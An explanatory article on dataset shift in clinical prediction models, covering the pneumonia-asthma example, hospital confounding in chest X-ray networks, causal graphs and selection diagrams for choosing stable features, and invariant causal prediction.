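# Judging during development whether a model will generalise: stable features under dataset shift

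## Why a test on held-out data does not show that a model will work elsewhere

A predictive model estimates an unknown quantity, called the target (Y), from recorded quantities, called the features (X). In a hospital, Y might be whether a patient with pneumonia will die, and X the patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Developers fit the model to past cases for which they have both X and Y. Other people then use it on new cases, often in a different place and some years later, when the relation between X and Y may be different. Dataset shift is any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of X and Y. Researchers, many of them in medicine, study what developers can learn about this risk before deployment. One of their main proposals is to prefer features whose relation to the target will stay the same.

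### What the test measures

A loss function ℓ gives the penalty for predicting f(x) when the truth is y. Squared error, (y − f(x))², is a common choice. What matters to a user is the expected loss, the average penalty over the distribution P from which the cases come:

R_P(f) = E_P[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) ]

Developers don't know P, so they estimate R_P(f) by setting aside a random part of the data, fitting the model to the rest, and averaging the loss over the part they set aside. If the cases are independent draws from P and the held-out ones played no role in the fitting, this average is an unbiased estimate, and its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of held-out cases. Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small dataset. The developer splits it into, say, ten parts, fits ten models that each leave out a different part, scores each model on the part it left out,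 and averages the ten scores.

Both procedures expose overfitting, where a model has memorised accidents of its training cases, but neither provides evidence about the expected loss under a different distribution Q. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) point out in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* that randomly splitting one dataset gives the training and test data the same distribution by default. An environment is any setting that produces data in its own way, such as one hospital, region or year. Source environments supply the training data, and target environments are those where people will use the model. A random split of source data gives no information about how the source and target environments differ. More data from the same distribution makes the estimate of R_P(f) more precise but leaves R_Q(f) as uncertain as before. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Causal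 Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that even models trained on large datasets remain vulnerable whenever the deployment environment differs.

The opposite mistake is to treat every change in a score as dataset shift. In *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) simulated models trained on 10,000 cases and tested on 1,000 new datasets from the same source, so the scores varied only through sampling error. They therefore reserve the term dataset shift for systematic differences, which would remain however many cases one collected.

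### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known warning comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat the low-risk ones at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight prediction methods using data on 14,199 inpatients from 78 US hospitals. The researchers fitted their models to a random 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%, of whom about 11% died. The models did well on this test. Among the roughly 30% of test patients whom a model placed at lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% died.

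All these patients had been in hospital, but the plan was to treat some future patients at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. The ideal data would have come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but they judged such a trial unethical.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a rule-learning system that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, they are at much higher risk. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have favoured sending these patients home,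 even though their good results depended on hospital treatment.

A random split could not have exposed the asthma rule, because the rule was just as true of the held-out patients. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues used the same data and the same split to fit an additive model, whose terms a reader can inspect one at a time. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived (0.5 is guessing). Their model had an AUC of 0.857, the highest of the five they compared, and it contained the asthma rule. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and they suspect the same cause. In the 1990s the project had shelved its neural networks because nobody could inspect them for other rules of this sort, even though on one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

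The explanation by intensive care is a clinical judgement that nobody could check in the dataset, because its 46 variables do not include admission to intensive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the doctors say only that the pattern was "probably" true. They also suggest another possible explanation, that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner.

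### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) later measured the gap between internal and external accuracy in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They randomly divided the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into groups for training (70%), tuning (10%) and testing (20%), with no patient in more than one group. For pneumonia detection, they used the Indiana images only for external testing. The AUCs were as follows.

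| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues compared internal and external accuracy five times. Accuracy was significantly lower externally when the NIH model was tested at Mount Sinai, when the Mount Sinai model was tested at NIH, and when a model trained on data from both was tested at Indiana. The two single-site models showed no significant drop at Indiana, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a real drop there could have gone undetected.

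A developer who pooled the data and split it at random would have reported an AUC of 0.931, but the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on NIH's. The pooled figure was higher because the network could tell the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so in nearly three quarters of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It could use the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the hospital could also be identified from most other regions.

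To test whether the networks were using the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built cohorts of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the rate was 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out patients from those two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899, but the AUC at Indiana was 0.641. The Indiana estimates are imprecise, but the internal ones leave little doubt that the networks used the difference in rates. The same problem can also arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Holding out a whole hospital, as in leave-one-environment-out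 validation, is a harder test than holding out random patients.

### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of features and target factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

Any one of these factors can change while the factor paired with it stays fixed, which gives the four standard types of shift. Below, s marks the source environment and t the target environment. The examples follow Butler and colleagues.

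- **Covariate shift:** Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X), while Pₛ(Y | X) = Pₜ(Y | X). A model trained on younger patients meets an older population.
- **Concept shift:** Pₛ(Y | X) ≠ Pₜ(Y | X), while Pₛ(X) = Pₜ(X). A new treatment protocol alters what happens to patients with the same features.
- **Label shift:** Pₛ(Y) ≠ Pₜ(Y), while Pₛ(X | Y) = Pₜ(X | Y). A disease is commoner at the second hospital but causes the same symptoms.
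- **Change in P(X | Y):** Pₛ(X | Y) ≠ Pₜ(X | Y), while Pₛ(Y) = Pₜ(Y). A different scanner produces different images of the same disease.

Authors use these terms differently. Wan and colleagues drop the condition that the other distribution stays fixed, because several things tend to change at once in clinical data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish changes in how a disease appears in the body (manifestation shift) from changes in how a scanner records the same body (acquisition shift).

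The types of shift also overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) is proportional to P(X | Y) P(Y), so label shift normally changes P(Y | X) as well. A patient with the same shadow on an X-ray is less likely to have pneumonia where pneumonia is rare. The X-ray data contained more than one shift, because pneumonia rates differed and the labelling software for Mount Sinai also counted an image as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

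A developer who has identified the type of dataset shift may still not know how to correct it. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. The staff try the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients, but this helps little. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the solution is to calibrate the instruments. To foresee this, a developer has to describe how the data are produced.

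### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow A → B wherever A is a direct cause of B, meaning that forcing A to take different values would change the probabilities of B with everything else held constant. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that produces it from its direct causes, written P(variable | its causes).

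Castro and colleagues illustrate the basic causal patterns with sunlight. Sunlight damages skin cells, and the damage can lead to cancer (sunlight → damage → cancer). Sunlight also raises vitamin D, which makes it a common cause, or confounder, of vitamin D and cell damage. The two are therefore correlated in the data, although vitamin D pills would not affect the cells. If nobody recorded sun exposure, it would be a hidden confounder. Suppose genetic predisposition also contributes to cell damage. Damage is then a common effect, or collider, of sunlight and predisposition. These two causes are independent in the population but become associated among people with damaged cells, because someone whose cells were damaged despite little sun is more likely to have the predisposition.

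A rule called d-separation extends these patterns to graphs of any size. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables C blocks a path if either of these conditions holds:

- some node on the path is in C, and the path's arrows do not converge on that node;
- the path's arrows converge on some node, and neither that node nor anything downstream of it is in C.

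If C blocks every path between A and B, then A and B are independent given C. In the sunlight graph, the only path from vitamin D to cancer runs back to sunlight and then forward through damage. This path is open when C is empty and blocked when C contains sunlight or damage. Because of the second condition, adding a feature to a model can create a dependence that was absent before.

### Stable distributions, and an example

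Let Z be some of the features. The distribution P(Y | Z) is stable if

P_e(Y | Z) = P_e′(Y | Z) for every two environments e and e′ under consideration,

and Z is then a stable set. This is in essence the definition in Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, where the environments share one causal graph and differ in some of its mechanisms. They apply it to the pneumonia case. Asthma affects death directly and also through intensive care, and the admission policy, P(intensive care | asthma), differs between the source hospitals and triage. The probability of death given pneumonia and asthma is therefore unstable. Had the hospitals recorded intensive care, the probability of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have been stable under changes of that policy.

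Stability is always relative to a list of environments, or of mechanisms that may change. Selection diagrams mark these mechanisms with extra nodes in the graph. Even if the relation between the features Z and the outcome Y is stable, the average loss can still change when the distribution of Z changes.

A small model makes the definition concrete. Let

X1 ~ N(0, 1), Y = X1 + e, X2 = θY + h,

where e and h are independent N(0, 1) noise and the number θ depends on the environment. One can read X1 as a risk factor, Y as the severity of an illness, and X2 as a measurement that depends on local practice. The graph is X1 → Y → X2, and only the mechanism of X2 changes between environments. In the list of shifts above, this is a change in P(X | Y).

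Given X1 alone, Y is X1 plus noise, so

Y | X1 ~ N(X1, 1).

θ does not appear, and P(Y | X1) is stable. Now add X2. Because X2 depends on X1 only through Y, P(Y | X1, X2) is proportional to P(Y | X1) P(X2 | Y), that is, to

exp( −½(Y − X1)² − ½(X2 − θY)² ).

Collecting the terms in Y gives a normal distribution again:

Y | X1, X2 ~ N( (X1 + θX2) / (1 + θ²), 1 / (1 + θ²) ).

The mean and variance of P(Y | X1, X2) both depend on θ, so the distribution is unstable. The mean is (X1 + X2)/2 where θ = 1 and (X1 − X2)/2 where θ = −1, so a high X2 indicates a more severe illness in the first environment and a milder one in the second.

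## Writing down what may change and checking the features against it

The calculation for X2 relied on one fact about the environments: the mechanism of X2 changes between them and the mechanism of Y does not. Developers rarely know the equations behind their data, but they can often say which mechanisms will differ from one hospital to the next. With a causal graph, that is enough to check a set of features. There are four steps:

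1. Name the environments in which people will use the model.
2. Draw a causal graph of the target, the candidate features, and any unrecorded variable that affects more than one of them.
3. Mark the mutable variables, whose mechanisms may differ between these environments.
4. Choose a set of features and check whether it blocks every path from the marked changes to the target.

*From Development to Deployment* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) describes a three-part approach to preventing failures. Developers determine which shifts are likely, test whether a model is stable to them, and train models that are guaranteed to be stable. The first three steps above cover the first part, and the fourth is a stability test that developers can do on paper before they train anything.

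### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim introduced the notation for step 3 in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011) to work out when the result of a trial in one city would hold in another. A selection diagram is a causal graph with added selection nodes, usually drawn as squares, that point to the variables whose mechanisms may change. An arrow S → V means that P(V | its causes) may differ between environments. Leaving a variable without a selection node means assuming that its mechanism is the same in every environment.

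In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy and colleagues apply these diagrams to prediction. One can read S as a label for the environment, so a set of features Z is stable if

P(Y | Z, S) = P(Y | Z).

By d-separation, this holds whenever Z blocks every path between Y and every selection node. The guarantee covers any change to the marked mechanisms, however large, so developers don't have to predict the new hospital's practices. If any path stays open, the guarantee is lost, although a weak shift may still do little harm.

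For the small model above, the diagram is X1 → Y → X2 ← S. The arrows converge on X2, so the path from S to Y is blocked if the model leaves X2 out and open if it uses X2, which matches the algebraic result.

### How an extra feature can restore stability

Removing features is not always the way to make a model stable. In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and from the style of the image, such as its text, orientation and colouring. Each hospital department has its own equipment and protocols, so the style depends on the department, and this dependence may change. Departments also see different patients, which links the department to pneumonia. The image reflects both the disease and the style. Two paths therefore run from the selection node to pneumonia:

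S → style ← department → pneumonia

S → style → image ← pneumonia

The first path opens when the model uses the style or the image, because the style affects the image. The second path opens when the model uses the image without the style.

| Features | Open path from S to pneumonia | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither | Yes |
| Style | First | No |
| Image | Both | No |
| Image and style | First | No |
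| Image and department | Second | No |
| Image, style and department | Neither | Yes |

If nobody recorded the department, the only stable prediction is to give every patient the overall rate of pneumonia. Once the department is available, the model can use all the features.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays come from the wards, where 40% of patients have pneumonia, and half from the emergency department, where 10% do. Technicians add a text label to 90% of ward images and 10% of emergency images. Among patients with labelled images, the probability of pneumonia is

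(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.37.

At a second hospital the labelling habits are reversed, and the same calculation gives 0.13. A model that also has the department as an input would correctly predict 0.4 for a labelled ward patient at both hospitals.

This solution requires every department to appear in the training data, because the model can learn nothing about one that is missing. It also requires the rate of pneumonia within each department to be the same everywhere. If the rate varies, as seems likely for hospitals whose overall rates differ as much as those in the study by Zech and colleagues, a selection node points directly at pneumonia, the target, and no set of features can block that arrow. For some cases without a useful stable set, Subbaswamy and colleagues developed another method, graph surgery.

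*A Universal Hierarchy* also gives an equivalent check that marks edges instead of adding nodes. An edge is unstable if its strength may change, or if it points to a variable whose whole mechanism may change. P(Y | Z) is stable if the mechanism of Y is stable and no open path between Y and a feature in Z contains an unstable edge. To prove this, Subbaswamy and colleagues give each unstable edge a selection node that points to the variable at the edge's head. Any open path from such a node to Y then corresponds to an open path between a feature and Y that contains the unstable edge, unless the node points at Y itself. In the X-ray graph, the unstable edge is department → style. With only the image and the style as features, the path style ← department → pneumonia is open and contains that edge. Marking edges is more precise when only one of a variable's causes changes its influence.

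### Where shifts come from

Step 3 depends on someone thinking of the right changes. Butler and colleagues group the sources of shift in healthcare into three categories, which can overlap. Population-level shifts are changes in the patients, such as their age, severity of illness or access to care. A model built on hospital admissions may give the wrong probabilities in general practice, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. Exposure, selection and observation-level shifts come from how institutions treat, admit and measure people. For example, one clinic may weigh its patients while another asks them their weight, or two nurses may score the same patient's consciousness differently. Definition-level shifts change what a record means. When doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, they began to base the diagnosis on organ dysfunction instead of signs of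 inflammation. Similarly, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020.

These headings help developers place the selection nodes. If patients' ages differ, a node goes on age. If the measuring device changes, a node goes on the recorded value, not on the patient's true condition. If the definition of the disease to be predicted changes, a node goes on the target, so developers should look for this kind of change first.

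*Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, provides a more detailed aid, a checklist of questions about changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour, illustrated with published cases. A developer who thought only about biology would have missed the following three. A model for predicting deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when the data management software changed, because the new system recorded identical measurements differently. After the US Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight. In another study, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time at which doctors ordered the test was more important to a predictive model than the result.

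### One symptom with several causes

The graph is hard to replace with a direct measurement of the shift, because shifts that need different corrections can produce exactly the same distribution of recorded values. For the sepsis model that failed because of different monitors, suppose the average recorded heart rate is 90 beats per minute at the first hospital and 100 at the second. If the second hospital's patients really do have faster hearts, and the risk of sepsis at any given heart rate is the same, this is covariate shift, and reweighting the training cases would be reasonable. But if the second hospital's monitors read 10 beats too high, the right correction is to subtract 10 from each reading. Reweighting would instead give more influence to training patients whose hearts really did beat at 100.

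A change in P(Y | X) is just as ambiguous. Butler and colleagues list three possible causes: a mechanism has changed, a hidden confounder has become more or less common, or the data cover a different selection of people. They illustrate selection with a model that predicts whether patients with heart failure will return to hospital. In their example, heart failure and severe asthma are independent in the general population, but either can lead to admission. At a hospital with strict admission rules, patients without asthma must have had worse heart failure to be admitted, so asthma appears protective. The association would differ at a hospital that admits more freely.

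Leaving asthma out would solve only part of the problem, because the strict hospital's patients would still have worse heart failure on average. Admission is a collider in the graph, and a dataset of admitted patients always conditions on it. Butler and colleagues propose weighting each training case by 1 / P(admitted | asthma, heart failure) to imitate the population before selection. Estimating these weights requires data on people the hospital did not admit.

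### A dementia model from start to finish

Butler and colleagues divide the design of a model into four stages. In the first, problem conceptualisation, clinicians and engineers choose the target, the inputs and where the model will be used, and ask whether an important variable is missing. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. It is trained on data from research studies but will be used in clinics. Its inputs are p-tau217, a biomarker of amyloid in the brain, and whether the patient takes donepezil, a common drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease.

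Next comes the causal description. Neurodegeneration, which nobody observes directly, affects the biomarker, the prescription and the later severity of the dementia. Prescribing policy varies between clinics, so donepezil gets a selection node:

S → donepezil ← neurodegeneration → severity

neurodegeneration → biomarker

One clinic prescribes donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there means that severe dementia is probably close. Another clinic prescribes it at the first signs of dementia. A model trained on the first clinic's data would wrongly predict that many of the second clinic's patients will soon be severely ill.

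In the third stage, feasibility analysis, the team checks whether the stable features are good enough for a useful model, and considers limits such as cost, privacy and whether the model may update itself after deployment. The path from S to severity is open if the model uses donepezil, but blocked if it uses only the biomarker, because the features then include neither donepezil nor anything downstream of it.

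The last stage is the deployment strategy. Butler and colleagues choose P(severity | biomarker) and accept that it will be less accurate in development than a model with both features. They allow the team to keep donepezil in two cases. The first is when the loss of accuracy elsewhere is likely to be small, which a stress test can help to estimate. The second is when data from the new clinic are available beforehand, so the team can reweight to match that clinic's prescribing policy. The team can repeat the stages, for example to look for another variable to collect if it finds too few stable features.

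Sometimes a team cannot drop the unstable feature. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion, and their marking habits differ, but a melanoma model receives the ink as part of the image. Finlayson and colleagues cite a test of a commercial network whose specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, differed by up to 40% depending on the markings. Butler and colleagues suggest painting the marks out of the training images, or training on images from several sites with different marking habits.

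### When the graph is wrong

The dementia result depends on the absence of certain arrows from the graph, such as donepezil → severity. Doctors prescribe the drug for symptoms, so it could plausibly affect how severe they are two years later. If it does, a model without donepezil leaves the path S → donepezil → severity open, and a model with donepezil opens the path through neurodegeneration. Neither the biomarker alone nor the biomarker with donepezil would then be stable. The graph also lacks a selection node on neurodegeneration, although research volunteers and clinic patients may well be at different stages of the disease. An imperfect biomarker would not block the path from that node to severity.

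Omitting a hidden confounder from the graph can have the same effect, even in the simplest possible case. In S → X → Y, which is ordinary covariate shift, the set {X} is stable. If an unrecorded variable U also causes both X and Y, no set is stable, because using X opens the path S → X ← U → Y and leaving it out leaves S → X → Y open. Data on X and Y from one environment cannot distinguish these graphs, because either can produce any joint distribution of the two variables.

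A developer may also put a selection node in the wrong place. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose result planners want to apply in New York. Language skills differ between the cities. They don't affect the treatment or the outcome, but they are related to age, which neither city recorded. If New Yorkers acquire the skills younger and the cities have the same age distribution, the selection node belongs on skills, and the average effect of the treatment carries over unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the node belongs on age, and the average effect may not carry over, since age can alter the response to treatment. The recorded variables are not enough to tell which case holds.

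Experts can reasonably disagree about such placements. In another example, Butler and colleagues predict the diagnosis of lung cancer from smoking, weight loss and other variables, and ask what would happen if screening covered more people. Doctors would catch some cancers before patients lost much weight, so they draw a single arrow from screening policy to weight loss. Another expert could argue that wider screening also changes who receives a diagnosis, which is the target. Smoking can be part of a stable set under the first view, but no stable set exists under the second. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that real causal graphs are often incomplete or wrong, and that some influences, such as professional norms and how a hospital organises its work, may be impossible to describe in this way.

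### What data and sensitivity analysis can add

Data can still expose many errors in a graph, because the graph implies that certain variables are independent. The X-ray graph implies that style and pneumonia are independent within a department. If image style differs between patients with and without pneumonia in the same department, perhaps because technicians use portable machines for the sickest, the graph is wrong. Once an arrow from pneumonia to style is added, using style as a feature opens the path S → style ← pneumonia, so the full set of three features is no longer stable.

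Data from a second environment allow further tests, some of which don't need outcomes. The dementia graph implies that the biomarker has the same distribution at every clinic, because donepezil blocks the only path to it from S. A team could quickly check this by comparing biomarker results from two clinics, years before knowing which patients became severely ill. A clear difference would refute the graph, but agreement would be weaker evidence for it, because a small sample can miss a difference and, as Pearl and Bareinboim warn, two environments can have identical distributions and different mechanisms.

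When the data cannot settle a dispute about the graph, developers can examine how much the answer depends on the disputed part. If experts disagree about whether an arrow or a selection node exists, it is safer to include it. Extra arrows can open paths but never block them, so a set of features that passes the check in the fuller graph also passes in every graph made by deleting arrows from it. If the dispute is about the direction of an arrow, developers need to check each version separately. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest something similar when an algorithm has learned the graph from data, since it usually returns a class of graphs that fit equally well. Developers can be too cautious, though, because with a selection node on every variable, nothing learned in one environment would carry over to another.

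A developer who has some labelled cases from the target environment can also look for the shift without a graph. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, present a method called SGShift that keeps the source model's prediction h(X) fixed and learns a correction to it:

g(E[Y | X]) = h(X) + φ(X)ᵀδ

Here g puts the expected outcome on the model's scale, and φ(X) is usually the standardised features. The fitting procedure penalises the total size of the coefficients δ, which sets most of them to zero, and the features that keep a nonzero coefficient are treated as suspect. A stricter version adds a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the outcome. This version selects a feature only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

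Lyu and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets with simulated outcomes, so they knew which features had shifted. When few features had shifted, the knockoff version ranked them above the others with average AUCs of 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for three other methods. On one dataset, it found more than half of the shifted features from 100 labelled target cases and more than 85% from 500, with a false positive rate of 5%. They also compared real COVID-19 hospitalisations before and after the Omicron variant. Respiratory failure ranked highest; it had become less strongly associated with hospitalisation, consistent with other evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. *ShapShift* (2026) instead traces a change in a model's average prediction to changes in the conditional probabilities of subgroups.

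SGShift finds features whose predictive role has changed, but Lyu and colleagues say it is not designed to identify causal mechanisms. In the model with X1 and X2, when θ goes from 1 to 2, the best prediction of Y changes from 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 to 0.2·X1 + 0.4·X2. Both coefficients change, so a perfect correction would include both features, although only the mechanism of X2 is different. An expert who read the result as a list of mutable variables would put a selection node on X1 as well.

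## Choosing stable features from data collected in several environments

A developer who has no reliable graph can still search for stable sets of features if the training data come from two or more environments. The developer tests whether each set's relation to Y differs between the environments, and doesn't have to know which mechanisms changed or why. But this test can only detect relations that changed across the places and years the data cover.

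### Invariant causal prediction

The best-known method of this kind is invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Their aim was to find the direct causes of Y. If the environments differ in any mechanisms except that of Y, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same, so the direct causes form one of the stable sets. ICP has three steps:

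1. For every subset of the features, including the empty set, test whether its relation to Y is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that appear in every subset kept.

In the linear version, a subset S passes if the data are consistent with

Y = μ + Σ_{j∈S} γ_j X_j + ε,

where the coefficients and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and ε is independent of the features in S. Peters and colleagues offer two tests. One takes each environment in turn, fits a regression to the data from all the others, and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain (a Chow test). The other is faster. It fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of the errors between environments.

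Let S* be any set for which the linear model above is true, and let Ŝ be the set that ICP returns. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The test keeps S* with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the intersection cannot contain a feature from outside S*. This guarantee depends only on the test of S*, so ICP needs no correction for testing many subsets. The guarantee covers only false inclusions, so ICP may omit some or all of the true causes.

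S* is the set of direct causes only if the environments do not alter the mechanism of Y and, in the basic version, no hidden confounder links Y to its causes. The division into environments must also not depend on Y. If the target is illness severity, a developer with one large dataset could split it by year of admission but not by length of stay, because sicker patients stay longer.

Peters and colleagues simulated 100 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each. At α = 0.05, ICP's rate of false inclusions stayed at about 5% or less, while the rate for every other method reached 40% or more in some scenarios. ICP was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits noise that is not normally distributed.

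### The small model in two environments

In the earlier model X1 → Y → X2, Y = X1 + e and X2 = θY + h. Suppose the developer has plenty of data from two environments: A, where θ = 1 and X1 has variance 1, and B, where θ = 2 and X1 has variance 4. ICP tests all four subsets of {X1, X2}.

| Features | Environment A | Environment B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y 2 | Variance of Y 5 | No |
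| X1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |
| X2 | Slope 0.67, residual variance 0.67 | Slope 0.48, residual variance 0.24 | No |
| X1 and X2 | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | Slopes 0.2 and 0.4, residual variance 0.2 | No |

Only {X1} passes, so ICP returns X1.

If X1 instead has variance 1 in both environments, only θ differs. The variance of Y is then 2 in both, and the empty set and {X1} both pass. These two sets have no feature in common, so ICP returns nothing, however many cases the developer collects. The developer can rule out X2 from the change in θ, but can establish that X1 belongs in the answer only if something upstream of Y also changes.

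Peters and colleagues prove that, with enough data, ICP finds all the direct causes in a linear model with normal noise if each feature undergoes a suitable change on its own in at least one environment. Two environments are also enough if the noise in every feature changes between them. Hospitals rarely differ in these ways, but the conditions are not necessary, and a change in one well-placed cause can be enough to identify the others.

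A coincidence can make an unstable set look stable. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the small model in which Y has variance 1 and θ is 0.5 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The slope of Y on X2 is θ/(θ² + 1), which is 0.4 in both. A test that compared only slopes would therefore accept {X2}, but ICP's tests would reject it given enough data, because the residual variance is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second.

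When ICP returns nothing, the developer should look at the list of accepted subsets. If the empty set is on it, the environments may be too similar for ICP to identify any causes of Y. If no subset passed, the mechanism of Y may have changed between environments, there may be a hidden confounder, or the relation may not be linear. More varied environments would help with the first problem but not with the others.

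### Choosing the most predictive stable set

To avoid wrongly calling a feature a cause, ICP returns only the features that appear in every accepted set, and this intersection is often a poor choice for prediction. Suppose the small model has a third feature, X3 = Y + noise with variance 1, whose mechanism is the same in every environment. The set {X1, X3} is stable and has an expected squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for {X1}. ICP accepts both sets but returns only X1. The intersection may also be unstable. If two columns record the same cause of Y, a model needs only one of them, so neither appears in the intersection.

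In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) keep ICP's first two steps. For the third, they instead choose the subset with the lowest error on held-out source data from those that pass the test. If all the source environments are identical, this method selects all the useful features, while ICP returns the empty set.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues make three assumptions: some set of features S* is stable across the source environments, it is also stable in the target environment, and Y depends on it linearly with the same noise everywhere. Source data can be used to test the first assumption but not the second. They believe that no useful guarantee about an unseen environment is possible without an assumption of this kind.

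Their main theorem concerns worst-case risk. Consider all target environments in which P(Y | S*) is the same as in the source environments, whatever happens to the other features. Over this collection, the predictor f*(x) = E[Y | S*] minimises

sup_P E_P[ (Y − f(X))² ].

To see why, note that for any other predictor f and any environment Q in the collection, the collection also contains an environment P that has the same joint distribution of S* and Y as Q, but in which the remaining features are independent of both. Those features are useless for predicting Y in P, so f cannot do better there than f*. Because f* uses only S*, it has the same error in P as in Q. The error of f is therefore at least as large somewhere in the collection as the error of f* in Q. In the small model, P is the environment where θ = 0 and X2 is pure noise.

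A developer cannot use the theorem to choose among stable sets, because it applies to each of them with a different collection of environments. If P(Y) never changes, it applies even to the empty set, and the resulting model predicts the mean for everyone. The theorem's worst case may also be far worse than anything that would occur in a real hospital.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a separate result about average performance. Suppose θ takes a random value in each environment, with mean zero, and nothing else changes. A regression on all the features, fitted to the pooled source data, then has an expected error in new environments at least as high as that of the stable predictor. If the mean of θ is not zero, the stable predictor is sure to do better on average only when θ varies enough. When θ is nearly constant, X2 helps prediction in almost every environment, so dropping it loses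 useful information.

The stable-subset method was also tested on yeast, using measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples that each lacked one gene. The task was to predict one gene's activity from that of others in a held-out sample where one of the predictor genes had been deleted. Ordinary pooled regression did well in the 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target, but badly in 269 others where it was correlated with the target without causing it. The stable-subset method gave reasonable predictions in both groups and made fewer severe errors than pooling in the second. On a dataset of school results, it did no better or worse than pooling, perhaps because the schools differed too little.

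### When an unstable set passes the test

Failing to reject a set is weak evidence that it is stable, particularly in small samples. For ICP, accepting an extra set can only shrink the intersection, so its guarantee still holds. Wrongly accepting an unstable set does more harm when a method picks the most accurate accepted set, because unstable features are often highly predictive in the source data.

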